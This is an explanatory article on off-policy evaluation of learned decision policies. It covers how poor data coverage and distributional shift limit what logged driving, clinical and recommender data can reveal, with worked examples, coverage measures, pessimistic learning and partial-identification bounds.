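# Distributional shift and poor data coverage in the offline evaluation of learned policies

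## What it means to judge a policy from logged data

Offline evaluation estimates how well a decision-making rule would perform, using records of decisions that another person or system made. The rule may steer a car, time a drug dose, move a robot arm or choose the next film on a streaming service. Nobody has run it yet, and it is usually of interest because it would act differently from past practice, so the records may contain few or no precedents for what it would do. Researchers mostly call the subject "off-policy evaluation", or OPE.

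### Policies, rewards and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions and their consequences. A *situation* (called a "state" in the literature) is the information the decision-maker has at a given moment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples. An *action* is what the decision-maker then does, such as issuing a motor command or giving a treatment. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as 1 if a car gets past an obstacle without harm and 0 if it does not. The action also affects the next situation, in which the decision-maker must choose again.

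The *horizon* is the number of successive decisions over which the rewards add up. A website that picks a headline for a visitor makes one decision, so the horizon is one. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated robot tasks that allow up to 520 decisions.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or the probabilities of several actions. Its *value* is the average total reward it would earn if it ran. In the notation of Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, lightly adapted, the value of a policy π is

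$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward that follows decision t, H is the horizon, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1, all rewards count equally). E_π is the average over everything that might happen while π makes the decisions. Offline evaluation is difficult because this average is over what would happen under π, but the available data come from decisions made by a different policy.

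In robotics the formula is often simple. Deng and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the robot has completed its task at the end and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, a policy's value is its success rate. They point out that this number can be used to tell which of two policies is better and whether either is good enough to deploy. The second use is more demanding, because an estimator that overestimates every policy by the same amount will still rank them correctly.

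The *log* is a fixed record of situations, actions taken and outcomes. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose those actions, and the *candidate policy* is the one to be judged. The behaviour policy may combine several agents. Deng and colleagues describe robot data sets as pooling data from human operators, scripted controllers and earlier versions of the software, so nobody can say how probable a given action was when the robot took it. Many of these data sets also do not state whether the task succeeded.

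### Learning without trying things out

In reinforcement learning, a program normally learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. In offline learning, the program derives the best policy it can from logged data and doesn't act in the world until training is over. Wang (2021), in the lecture *OPE in Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes evaluating a given policy from finding a good one. Finding a good policy involves evaluation, since anyone who trains several policies must choose among them.

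The appeal of logged data is clearest when the decisions concern people. Jiang and Xie observe that patients, students and customers are part of the environment in which the policy acts, and that accurate simulators of human biology and psychology are scarce. Without a simulator, a half-trained program would have to experiment on real people, which it should not do. But nobody has observed how an untried policy performs. Steier holds that a policy learned from hospital records should not be used until someone can certify, with a stated level of confidence, that it improves on existing care.

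The OVISS study of 2025 used data from more than 14,000 patients to train a policy that decides when patients in septic shock should start on vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The study projected that mortality would have been markedly lower had the policy guided treatment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, compare this with the randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04 that includes no effect. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the trials tested whether to give the drugs rather than when to start them, and Murray and colleagues allow that timing may matter a good deal. They still regard the projection as a hypothesis and do not accept offline evaluation as a replacement for prospective testing.

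In driving, safety is a reason to evaluate offline. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites fatal collisions among the reasons for wanting to know how a model will drive before it drives. Elsewhere, the reasons have more to do with the money and labor that live trials require. In a robot trial, someone has to arrange the scene, supervise, and put everything back after a failure, and this work is repeated for every candidate policy and every revision. For recommendation systems, *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes using inexpensive offline estimates to select a few candidates for live experiments, which take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects. Live tests can also make the service worse for the users in them, a drawback that *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) considers alongside the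 expense.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that offline learning requires asking "what if" questions about what would have happened had the decision-maker done something other than what the log shows. These questions are unavoidable because a policy that always did what the log shows could do no better than past practice. Training also tends to make them harder to answer. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that methods which maximise estimated value drift toward treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

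### Why a test set works for classifiers and not for policies

Compare the way people test an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes. Jiang and Xie take the case of deciding whether a picture contains a cat. The tester sets aside n labelled pictures that played no part in training, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how far the measured error rate can lie from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

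$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

For 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 1.4 percentage points. Nothing in the expression depends on the classifier. The same 10,000 pictures will score a program that somebody writes next year, however strange its answers, because the label is there whatever the program answers. (The tester must not have tuned the program to those pictures, and the pictures it will meet in use must resemble them.)

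A decision log records the outcome of only the action taken. The outcome that another action would have had is a *missing outcome*, usually called a counterfactual outcome. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem using a log from Yahoo's front page. The log showed whether visitors clicked on the article displayed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. The paper's method keeps only the visits in which the candidate policy would have picked the same article. Because the behaviour policy chose uniformly at random among K articles, the method keeps one visit in K on average. With twenty articles, it discards an average of nineteen visits in twenty, even though the log was randomised for this purpose.

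In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) turned classification data sets into logs, which shows how much information a log leaves out. One of their data sets has 20,000 examples in 26 classes. A full label identifies the right answer and rules out the other 25. For each test example, they drew one answer at random and kept only its score. In 25 cases out of 26 the draw is wrong, and the record then rules out one class and leaves the other 25 open. Because they still had the full labels, they could compare their estimates with the truth, which is impossible with a log from a hospital.

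Real logs are seldom as balanced as their artificial one. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) calls logged data "incomplete" and also "biased", because the choices the old system favoured take up most of the record.

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) uses a simulator to build something close to a fully labelled set for driving. Each of 606 selected decision points was run thirteen times, once with the expert driver's own manoeuvre and twelve times with some other degree of braking, accelerating or steering, held for 2.5 seconds. On a real road, only one of the thirteen outcomes would be observed. With all thirteen, the researchers could score any rule for choosing among the manoeuvres by looking up the results, much as one scores a classifier.

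### A thousand encounters with a stopped car

In this invented example, a log holds 1,000 encounters in which a driver comes upon a stopped car. Each driver makes one decision, so the horizon is 1. The reward is 1 if the encounter ends safely and 0 otherwise. The task is to evaluate two candidate policies from this log.

| Action | Times in the log | Ended safely | Share safe | Candidate A | Candidate B |
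|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 990 | 980 | 0.990 | 50% | 80% |
| Swerve | 10 | 9 | 0.900 | 50% | 0% |
| Take the hard shoulder | 0 | no record | no record | 0% | 20% |

The tilt toward braking exaggerates a real tendency among drivers. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) reports that braking is the most common avoidance response in ordinary traffic and in driving simulators. A candidate policy that swerves more often can still be reasonable. According to *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), drivers are reluctant to steer in an emergency even though steering, with or without braking, is the better way to avoid an obstacle.

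With one decision per encounter, a policy's value is the share of safe endings for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. For the drivers in the log it is 989 out of 1,000, or 0.989. For candidate A it is

$$0.5 \times \frac{980}{990} + 0.5 \times \frac{9}{10} \approx 0.945$$

So A looks worse than the drivers, with more than five accidents per hundred encounters compared with their one. But half of this estimate rests on the ten swerves among the thousand records. If one more swerve had gone wrong, the estimate would be 0.895. If all ten had ended well, it would be 0.995, and A would look better than the drivers. One more accident among the 990 braking encounters would change it by only 0.0005. With nine successes in ten, the usual exact 95% interval for the success rate of swerving runs from about 0.55 to 0.997, which puts A's value anywhere from 0.77 to 0.99 even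 if one treats the braking figure as settled.

The calculation also assumes that the ten swerves happened in encounters much like the rest. The same 2021 review notes that real drivers steer more readily at high speed and close to the obstacle, so the swerves could come from the harder encounters, which would make 0.9 too pessimistic. If drivers instead swerved only when the next lane was clear, 0.9 would be too optimistic. The example ignores such differences between encounters.

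Candidate B's value, by contrast, cannot be estimated directly from the log. Its braking contributes 0.8 × 980/990, or about 0.792. The rest is 0.2 times the share of hard-shoulder manoeuvres that end safely, and the log contains no such manoeuvres. Since that share must be between 0 and 1, B's value lies between about 0.792 and 0.992. More data of the same kind would not help estimate the share, even if the log held a million encounters, because nobody in them takes the shoulder.

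*Coverage* is the degree to which a log contains the situations and actions that the candidate would produce. Here the log provides little coverage for A and none for a fifth of B's decisions. *Distributional shift* is the difference between the situations and actions in the log and those that arise when the candidate runs. Swerves make up 1% of the log but would make up half of A's driving. Over a longer horizon the situations shift too, because a car that has swerved makes its next decision in another lane, with different traffic around it.

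### Three routes to an estimate

Reweighting the log means weighting each recorded outcome by how likely the candidate is to take the recorded action compared with the behaviour policy. Fitting a value function means training a model on the log to predict future reward from a situation and an action, then averaging its predictions over the actions the candidate would choose. Building a model of the world means writing or learning a simulator of how actions change the situation, then running the candidate in it.

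*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) evaluates its treatment policies with all three methods and a hybrid of the first two, because the methods make different kinds of errors. Dudík and colleagues had described the main trade-off for single decisions: predicted rewards tend to be wrong in a consistent direction, whereas reweighted rewards are right on average but vary widely when the candidate policy differs much from past practice.

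Because there are only three actions and the encounters do not differ, reweighting and simple averages of the recorded outcomes both give 0.945 for candidate A, and both depend on the same ten swerves. For candidate B, the log contains no hard-shoulder manoeuvres to reweight, so even a very large weight cannot help. A fitted value function or a simulator will still produce a figure for the shoulder, but that figure must be based on something other than recorded shoulder manoeuvres, such as an assumption that they resemble swerves or a programmer's idea of how wide and empty a hard shoulder is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise concludes that offline evaluation can help to select among policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logged data do not support.

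## Why logged data covers so few decisions

Candidate A relies on a manoeuvre that is rare in the stopped-car log, and candidate B relies on one that never appears there. A useful measure of coverage has to distinguish these cases.

### Support, density ratio and concentrability

The weakest requirement is *support*: the behaviour policy must have had some chance of doing whatever the candidate might do in the same situation. With π for the candidate and π_b for the behaviour policy, this means that for every situation s and action a,

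$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$$

Jiang and Xie show that when support holds, reweighting the log gives the right value on average. But a chance of one in a million satisfies the condition just as well as a chance of one in two. Theorists therefore also use the *density ratio*, which is the candidate's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's, and look at its largest value:

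$$w_{\max} = \max_{s,a} \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

If the shares in the log stand in for the drivers' probabilities, the stopped-car ratios are these:

| Action | Share of log | Candidate A | Ratio for A | Candidate B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the hard shoulder | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0.2 | infinite |

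The largest ratio is 50 for candidate A and infinite for candidate B. For a single decision, Jiang and Xie's error bound for reweighting grows with √(w_max/n), where w_max is the largest ratio and n is the number of records. A ratio of 50 therefore requires fifty times as many records as a ratio of 1 for the same guarantee.

An action's share of the log is only an estimate of the behaviour policy's probability of taking it, and this matters most when the share is zero. Suppose drivers take the hard shoulder once in 10,000 encounters. Support then holds, and the ratio for candidate B is 2,000 rather than infinite. A log of 1,000 encounters would still have a 90% chance of containing no such manoeuvre, and someone with only that log could not tell whether drivers take the hard shoulder rarely or never.

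When one decision follows another, the situations differ between the policies as well as the actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the *concentrability coefficient*. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of a policy's decisions, with later ones discounted, in which it is in situation s and takes action a, and let d^b(s,a) be the share of the log with the same pair. The coefficient is

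$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

It is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1. Chen and colleagues define it for the best possible policy, but the formula works for any policy.

The action ratio is not enough because it leaves out how often each policy reaches the situation in which it acts. Suppose the example includes a second decision, made after a driver has swerved into the next lane. The drivers always slow down there, and candidate A would do the same, so the action ratio at that point is 1. But A is in the next lane after half of its encounters, while the drivers were there after one in a hundred, so slowing down in the next lane is fifty times as common under A as in the log.

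### More records, or different ones

A log ten times as long, from the same drivers, would hold about 9,900 braking encounters, 100 swerves and no use of the hard shoulder, so the ratios would not change. The estimate for candidate A would still become more precise, because the standard error of the success rate for swerving would fall from about 0.095 to 0.03. The range for candidate B would stay as wide.

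Librarians have the same difficulty when they decide which electronic books to keep. If nobody has opened a book, it may be that nobody wants it or that no reader ever came across it. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) concludes that collecting more of the same usage data cannot settle which it is.

In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) study policies that run indefinitely and aim for the highest average reward. Such a policy may pass through some situations only at the start and then settle into others that it visits repeatedly. They prove that in some cases no learner can find a near-optimal policy from a log that covers only the situations where the best policy settles, however many records the log contains. Adding a limited number of records from the early situations is enough to make learning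 one possible.

The data an evaluator should ask for depends on the source of the uncertainty. Sun, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, split the uncertainty of a predicted reward into two parts. One part comes from having too few relevant examples, and collecting more reduces it. The other comes from randomness that the recorded features do not explain, and recording more features, such as a patient's additional test results, helps more with that part. They train several models on the same log, then estimate the first part from how much the models' predictions differ and the second from how much spread each model predicts. This gives a warning before anyone runs the candidate policy, although models that share a mistaken assumption about an untried action could all make the same wrong prediction.

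### Untried actions and unseen outcomes

A log with no crashes can still put an upper limit on a manoeuvre's crash rate, as long as the log includes the manoeuvre. Suppose drivers tried it 1,000 times without crashing. If the true crash probability is p, the chance of seeing no crashes is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the bound for n tries without a crash is close to 3/n.

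With no tries at all, the same expression is (1 − p)^0, which equals 1 for every p. A crash rate of zero and a crash rate of 100% fit the data equally well, so there is no bound. Even a few tries help a little: ten without a crash put the rate below about 26%. (The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and resemble the ones that the candidate will face.)

A candidate that drives exactly as the logged drivers did has a ratio of 1 everywhere, which is the best possible coverage, even if the log contains no crash. Logging more miles of ordinary driving will tighten the bound on its crash rate, though very rare crashes require an enormous number of miles. A log could also contain hundreds of crashes, all after braking, and provide no direct evidence about steering onto the hard shoulder.

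### Where narrow logs come from

Skilled people tend to do the same thing in the same situation, and most situations they meet are ordinary. In the raw fleet recordings used for *HelloWorld* (2026), a system that generates driving scenes, 82.8% of clips are tagged "straight road" and 84.1% are tagged as medium speed. Curves, night, rain, intersections and interactions with pedestrians each account for a few percent at most. *CorrectAD* (2025) cites a figure of 73.9% driving straight for nuScenes, a public driving data set. For nuPlan, another public data set, *FlowDrive* (2025) estimates that a million sampled training scenarios might include about 350,000 in which the car is stationary and about one in which it changes lanes with a vehicle ahead. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, searched its recordings for unusual and difficult scenes to build the data set *WOD-E2E* (2025), and only 0.03%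 of the driving qualified after human review.

These figures describe how often situations and manoeuvres occur, not what drivers chose when several options were open. A candidate policy that goes straight on a straight road has excellent coverage there. The figures matter for decisions in rare situations, where the evidence has to come from a few records. But an uneven log can still contain many examples of a rare situation. In 90,000 scenes from a working driverless fleet, *SCOUT* (2025) found that 45 of 68 types of traffic conflict had an imbalance worse than 70 to 30, but a type that occurred in only 1% of those scenes would still supply 900 examples.

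Recording more of the rare manoeuvres helps less than one might expect, because most of each recording shows ordinary driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) used a driving simulator to make recordings with a balanced mix of manoeuvres. The researchers then cut these into the five-frame windows that the learning program receives. Of these windows, 89% showed straight driving and only 2.0% contained any braking. A 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of approaching the junction and leaving it. Similarly, a typical turn in *HelloWorld* fills eight seconds of a 40-second clip. Developers can also show the rare cases to a program more often during training, as *FlowDrive* does, but repeating the same recorded lane change does not add any new outcomes.

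Hospitals have few patients relative to the number of treatment choices doctors can make. Much research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses data on 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and classifies the treatment in each four-hour period as one of 25 combinations of five intravenous fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The study sets aside 2,941 patients for evaluating policies. About one in ten patients died overall, so the evaluation set should contain roughly 280 deaths.

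The records also omit the probabilities that the density ratio requires. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) know what clinicians gave each patient but not how likely the clinicians were to give something else. They estimate this from the treatment of similar patients, and during training they exclude any treatment whose estimated probability is below a threshold. To avoid weights of zero in the evaluation, they then blend the learned policy with the estimated clinicians' policy in a nine-to-one ratio. The resulting estimate is therefore for the blend, which has better coverage than the learned policy alone.

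Rules and guidelines further narrow the range of decisions in clinical records. Sun, Chan and colleagues use the example of a new guideline for allocating donor livers. If doctors followed the old guideline, their records will be informative about patients whom both guidelines treat alike, but much less informative about patients whom the new guideline would treat differently.

Safety measures also limit which decisions get logged. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) note in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that in robotics and healthcare, only qualified policies may collect data, or a supervisor intervenes before a catastrophe. An intervention also cuts the record short. If a safety driver takes the wheel, the log shows that the car was heading into danger but not what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

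Software can produce even narrower logs than people do, because it may choose the same action every time. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, report that large commercial recommendation systems often do this, since choosing randomly among a huge number of items is inefficient and risky. In their small example, a system could show three items in six different orders but always uses the same one. If a candidate policy uses that order a tenth of the time, the log has no data on the other 90% of its decisions. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from noise. If the behaviour policy gives every action some minimum probability, reweighting may be imprecise, but with a deterministic log the data do not determine the answer.

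Tanaka and colleagues partly solve this problem by using the randomness in users' clicks. Even when the order is fixed, whether a user clicks on a given item is partly a matter of chance. Their method replaces the ratio of the probabilities of showing an order with the ratio of the probabilities that a user clicks on an item. In the example, this reduces the largest ratio from infinity to 2.4. The method requires that what users do after clicking, such as buying, does not depend on the other items in the list. An item must also have had some chance of a click under the old system, which excludes items that the system never showed.

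Items that the system never showed can make up almost the whole catalogue. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) tested a reranking model, which reorders a list of suggestions, with 500 users and 49,157 items. The top item on every user's list was one of the same three, and fewer than 30 items accounted for 80% of all showings. This was an experiment, not a commercial log, but a log from such a system would contain almost nothing about most of its catalogue. Users narrow the record further by choosing what to click or rate. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) therefore warns against reading a missing click as a lack of interest. No past policy could have produced records for items that are new to the catalogue, which *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats as a separate and harder case.

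Choosing actions at random while collecting the log would widen its coverage. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that if nothing is known about the future candidate or the rewards, giving every action the same probability is the best design in the worst case. With three actions, the density ratio could then never exceed 3. But a website that did this would often show people things they do not want, and a car that did it would take the hard shoulder in a third of its encounters with stopped vehicles. The usual compromise is a small amount of randomness, which Jiang and Xie report for systems that make single decisions, such as choosing a news article. This is easier to accept when a bad choice only loses a click than when it may cause an injury.

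### Which policy the log has to cover

The same log can have excellent coverage for one purpose and none for another. If braking is the best response to a stopped car, the best policy has a concentrability coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, a nearly perfect value. The coefficient is 50 for candidate A and infinite for candidate B.

Early theory required the log to cover every policy, so that a learner could estimate them all and choose the best. Chen and colleagues call this often unrealistic, since nobody can change how past data were collected, and unnecessary for finding one near-optimal policy. For that, it is enough that the log covers what the best policy would do, a condition known as *single-policy concentrability*. This is still a standard assumption. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), for instance, requires coverage of the policy that is best under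 the paper's objective, which includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a learner with enough records can get arbitrarily close to the best policy if the coefficient is finite, but that if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy "without further assumptions". That qualification leaves room for outside knowledge about the untried actions. Even a finite coefficient is not always enough when a program has to generalise across many situations. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) builds one of its hard cases from an evaluation problem in which the coefficient is bounded for every policy.

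Offline evaluation needs the log to cover the candidate policy, whether or not that policy is good. In one respect, this is easier to check than coverage of the best policy, because an evaluator who knows the behaviour policy's probabilities can compute the density ratio for candidate A. Computing the best policy's coefficient would require knowing which policy is best, which can't be determined from the log alone. If the hard shoulder were always safe, the best policy would use it and the coefficient would go from 1.01 to infinity, even though the log would be the same.

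### Does pessimistic learning solve the problem?

A narrow log may not be much of a problem if the goal is only to find one good policy. Many offline learning algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning that they lower their estimates for actions with little data. Their strong theoretical guarantees are a serious reason to doubt that poor coverage matters as much as it seems to.

Chen and colleagues show how a learner can fail without pessimism. The learner chooses between two options whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, and each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log has one record of the worse option, and the rest are of the better one. If the learner picks the option with the higher average in the log, a single high reward can make it choose the worse option. The probability of this is at least 7.5%, however many records of the better option the log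 contains.

The remedy is to compare *lower confidence bounds* rather than averages. For an action a with N_a records and a recorded average of r̄_a, the learner computes

$$\bar r_a - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

where A is the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of error. It then picks the action with the highest result. In the stopped-car example, with δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.11 for braking and 1.05 for swerving. The bounds are therefore 0.88 and −0.15, and the learner brakes. (The formula allows for more noise than rewards of 0 and 1 can have, so the penalties are larger than necessary.) For the hard shoulder, the penalty is infinite.

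With a probability of at least 1 − δ, and given a modest minimum number of records, the chosen action falls short of the best by no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

where C* is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy and N the total number of records. If braking is best, this comes to about 0.30 for the log of 1,000 encounters. That is a weak promise in a setting where the drivers already end 98.9% of encounters safely. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take almost 900,000 encounters. The learner will usually do much better than the guarantee, but someone who needs a certificate has only the guarantee.

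For longer horizons, an algorithm known as VI-LCB subtracts a similar penalty from the estimated value of each rarely recorded action and works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. An action that leads only to poorly recorded situations thus gets a low value too. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs a number of records on the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

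where S is the number of possible situations and γ the discount factor. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a matching lower bound: apart from logarithmic factors, no method can manage with fewer records in the worst case. The number of possible actions does not appear in the formula. A log can leave any number of actions untried without harming the result, as long as the best policy doesn't need them.

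A pessimistic learner can therefore find a good policy from a narrow log, at least when C* is small. However, it does not evaluate the actions it avoids. It would brake whether the hard shoulder was safer than braking or deadly. For candidate B, a pessimistic estimate uses the worst possible value for the hard shoulder and gives 0.792, the bottom of the range that the log already allowed. This gives a company no new information about whether B is better than its present drivers.

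Experiments by Li, Misra and colleagues show that a policy can behave well even when it is trained on wrong rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks, many of them with rewards that were deliberately set to zero, replaced with random numbers, or reversed in sign. In a task where a hopping robot must move forward quickly without falling, the policies trained on wrong rewards often performed significantly better than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases better than policies trained on the correct rewards.

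Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct": a pessimistic learner tends to stay in situations that the log covers. In the hopping task, recordings ended when the robot fell, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time mostly stays upright. In a running task where all recordings had the same length, wrong rewards in most cases produced at best something close to imitation. Wrong rewards did more harm when the log was more varied, because a policy could stay within it in more ways, some of them bad. The researchers conclude that diverse data may be unnecessary for learning and can hurt when the rewards are unreliable. They caution that if a log's bias conflicts with what the user wants, even correct rewards would not lead to the right behaviour.

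A learner that performs well even when the sign of every reward is reversed cannot have succeeded by estimating value correctly. It succeeded because of who collected the data and when they stopped recording, so its success is not evidence that the log can be used to evaluate a policy that goes beyond the situations the log covers.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that actions outside the log are uncertain rather than bad, and that a policy that gives such an action almost no probability will rarely try it later, even if a trial would show it to be better. They would keep these actions available and let the policy correct itself once it is running. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also drops the explicit penalty on actions outside the log. Its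 coverage condition averages over the models of the environment that remain plausible given the log, which is a weaker requirement than coverage under the worst of them. However, Ni and colleagues would need new trials to estimate the value of an action missing from the log, such as driving on the hard shoulder, and the averaging requires prior assumptions about which environments are plausible.

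## What can be known about outcomes that were never recorded

An evaluator who cannot run new trials has to estimate the outcome of using the hard shoulder from a log in which nobody used it. Statisticians have long faced the same problem in studies of medical treatments and social programmes, where each person gets one treatment and nobody sees what would have happened to that person under another.

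### Potential outcomes

The usual framework for unrecorded outcomes assigns each occasion a *potential outcome* for every available action, including those not taken. For an encounter with a stopped car, let Y(brake), Y(swerve) and Y(shoulder) be the rewards that would follow the three manoeuvres. The log contains only the reward for the manoeuvre that was chosen, so the other two are missing.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing the same unit's outcomes under two different treatments the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and credited the framework to the statistician Donald Rubin. One of Holland's examples is a child who spends fourth grade on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. A test at the end of the year shows the result of the course the child took, and nobody can send the child back to take the other.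 We can flick a light switch both ways and see what each position does, but only by assuming that the wiring stays the same from one moment to the next. The test would be much less convincing if the light had been going on and off by itself.

An evaluator likewise has to use other occasions in place of the missing ones. For averages over many encounters, this is legitimate under three conditions. *Overlap*, the support condition, requires that the drivers sometimes take the action in question in every kind of situation. *No hidden common cause* means that, among encounters that look alike in the log, the drivers' choices were unrelated to how each manoeuvre would have turned out. *Stability* means that an action will have the same typical results when the candidate runs as it had when the drivers took it. Stability could fail for the hard shoulder if a whole fleet began to use it, because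 the shoulder would no longer be empty.

In symbols, let A be the action that the driver took and Y the recorded reward. For an action a in situation s,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid s] = \mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid s, A=a] = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid s, A=a]$$

The left side is the average result if everyone in situation s took action a. If there is no hidden common cause, this equals the average among the drivers who did take it. Stability lets their recorded rewards stand for those that the candidate would earn, and overlap guarantees that there are such drivers. Averaging over situations and over the candidate's choices gives its value:

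$$V(\pi) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s, A=a]$$

The figure of 0.945 for candidate A relies on all three conditions. Holland describes assumptions of this kind as usually untestable. Randomisation helps with one of them, because no hidden cause can influence the choice of action if a computer picks it at random, as in the Yahoo log. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls an ideal randomised experiment perhaps the only setting in which scientists agree that the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible for data from passive observation.

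### Two worlds with the same log

Manski, following a 1949 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, separates two reasons that data can fail to answer a question. *Sampling error* comes from having a finite number of records, and it shrinks as the number grows. A failure of *identification* would remain even with an infinite log that revealed the exact probability of everything it could record. Candidate A's ten swerves are a problem of sampling error, as long as there is no hidden common cause, and Candidate B's hard shoulder is a problem of identification.

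Two worlds could differ only in what happens when a driver pulls onto the hard shoulder, which always ends safely in one and is always fatal in the other. If no driver in either world ever uses the shoulder, both worlds produce any given log with the same probability. Econometricians call such worlds *observationally equivalent*. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, surveys methods that report every answer compatible with the data and the assumptions, instead of picking one.

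Candidate B's value is about 0.992 in the safe world and 0.792 in the fatal one. Any offline evaluation method computes its answer from the log, which is the same in both worlds, so it gives the same answer v in both. Its errors are |0.992 − v| and |v − 0.792|, which add up to at least 0.20, so the answer is wrong by at least 0.10 in one of the worlds. Answering 0.892, the midpoint, keeps the error to about 0.10 in either world, which is the best possible guarantee. This limit applies to every estimator, however many records or how much computing power it uses.

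The log also cannot correct a prior opinion about the shoulder. Suppose an engineer thinks the safe world is nine times as likely as the fatal one. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the log's probabilities in the two worlds. That ratio is 1, so the odds are still nine to one after a million encounters. The opinion may still be a good one if it comes from crash tests or knowledge of road design.

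### Bounds that hold in both worlds

The range given earlier for candidate B, from 0.792 to 0.992, follows from a general rule. Let V_c be the reward that comes from decisions the log covers, and u the share of decisions that it does not cover. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the uncovered decisions contribute at least 0 and at most u, so

$$V_c \le V(\pi) \le V_c + u$$

For candidate B, V_c is about 0.792 and u is 0.2. The width of the range is u, whatever the number of records.

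Researchers call these *Manski bounds*. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, derive them for surveys, where their width equals the share of people who don't answer. They report that fewer than 2% of people respond to many recent US election polls. Without any assumption about nonrespondents, a politician's support could be almost anything, however many people the pollster calls. Pollsters publish much narrower ranges because they assume people who don't respond resemble those who do.

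In practice V_c is itself an estimate, so the range needs a margin for sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), which evaluates untried ways of matching reviewers to papers, shows how to add one. For pairings without records, it fills in the lowest possible rating and then the highest, and it extends the resulting range by a confidence margin at each end. For candidate B, the margin would be about 0.004 with 1,000 encounters and 0.0004 with 100,000, but the gap would be 0.20 in both cases.

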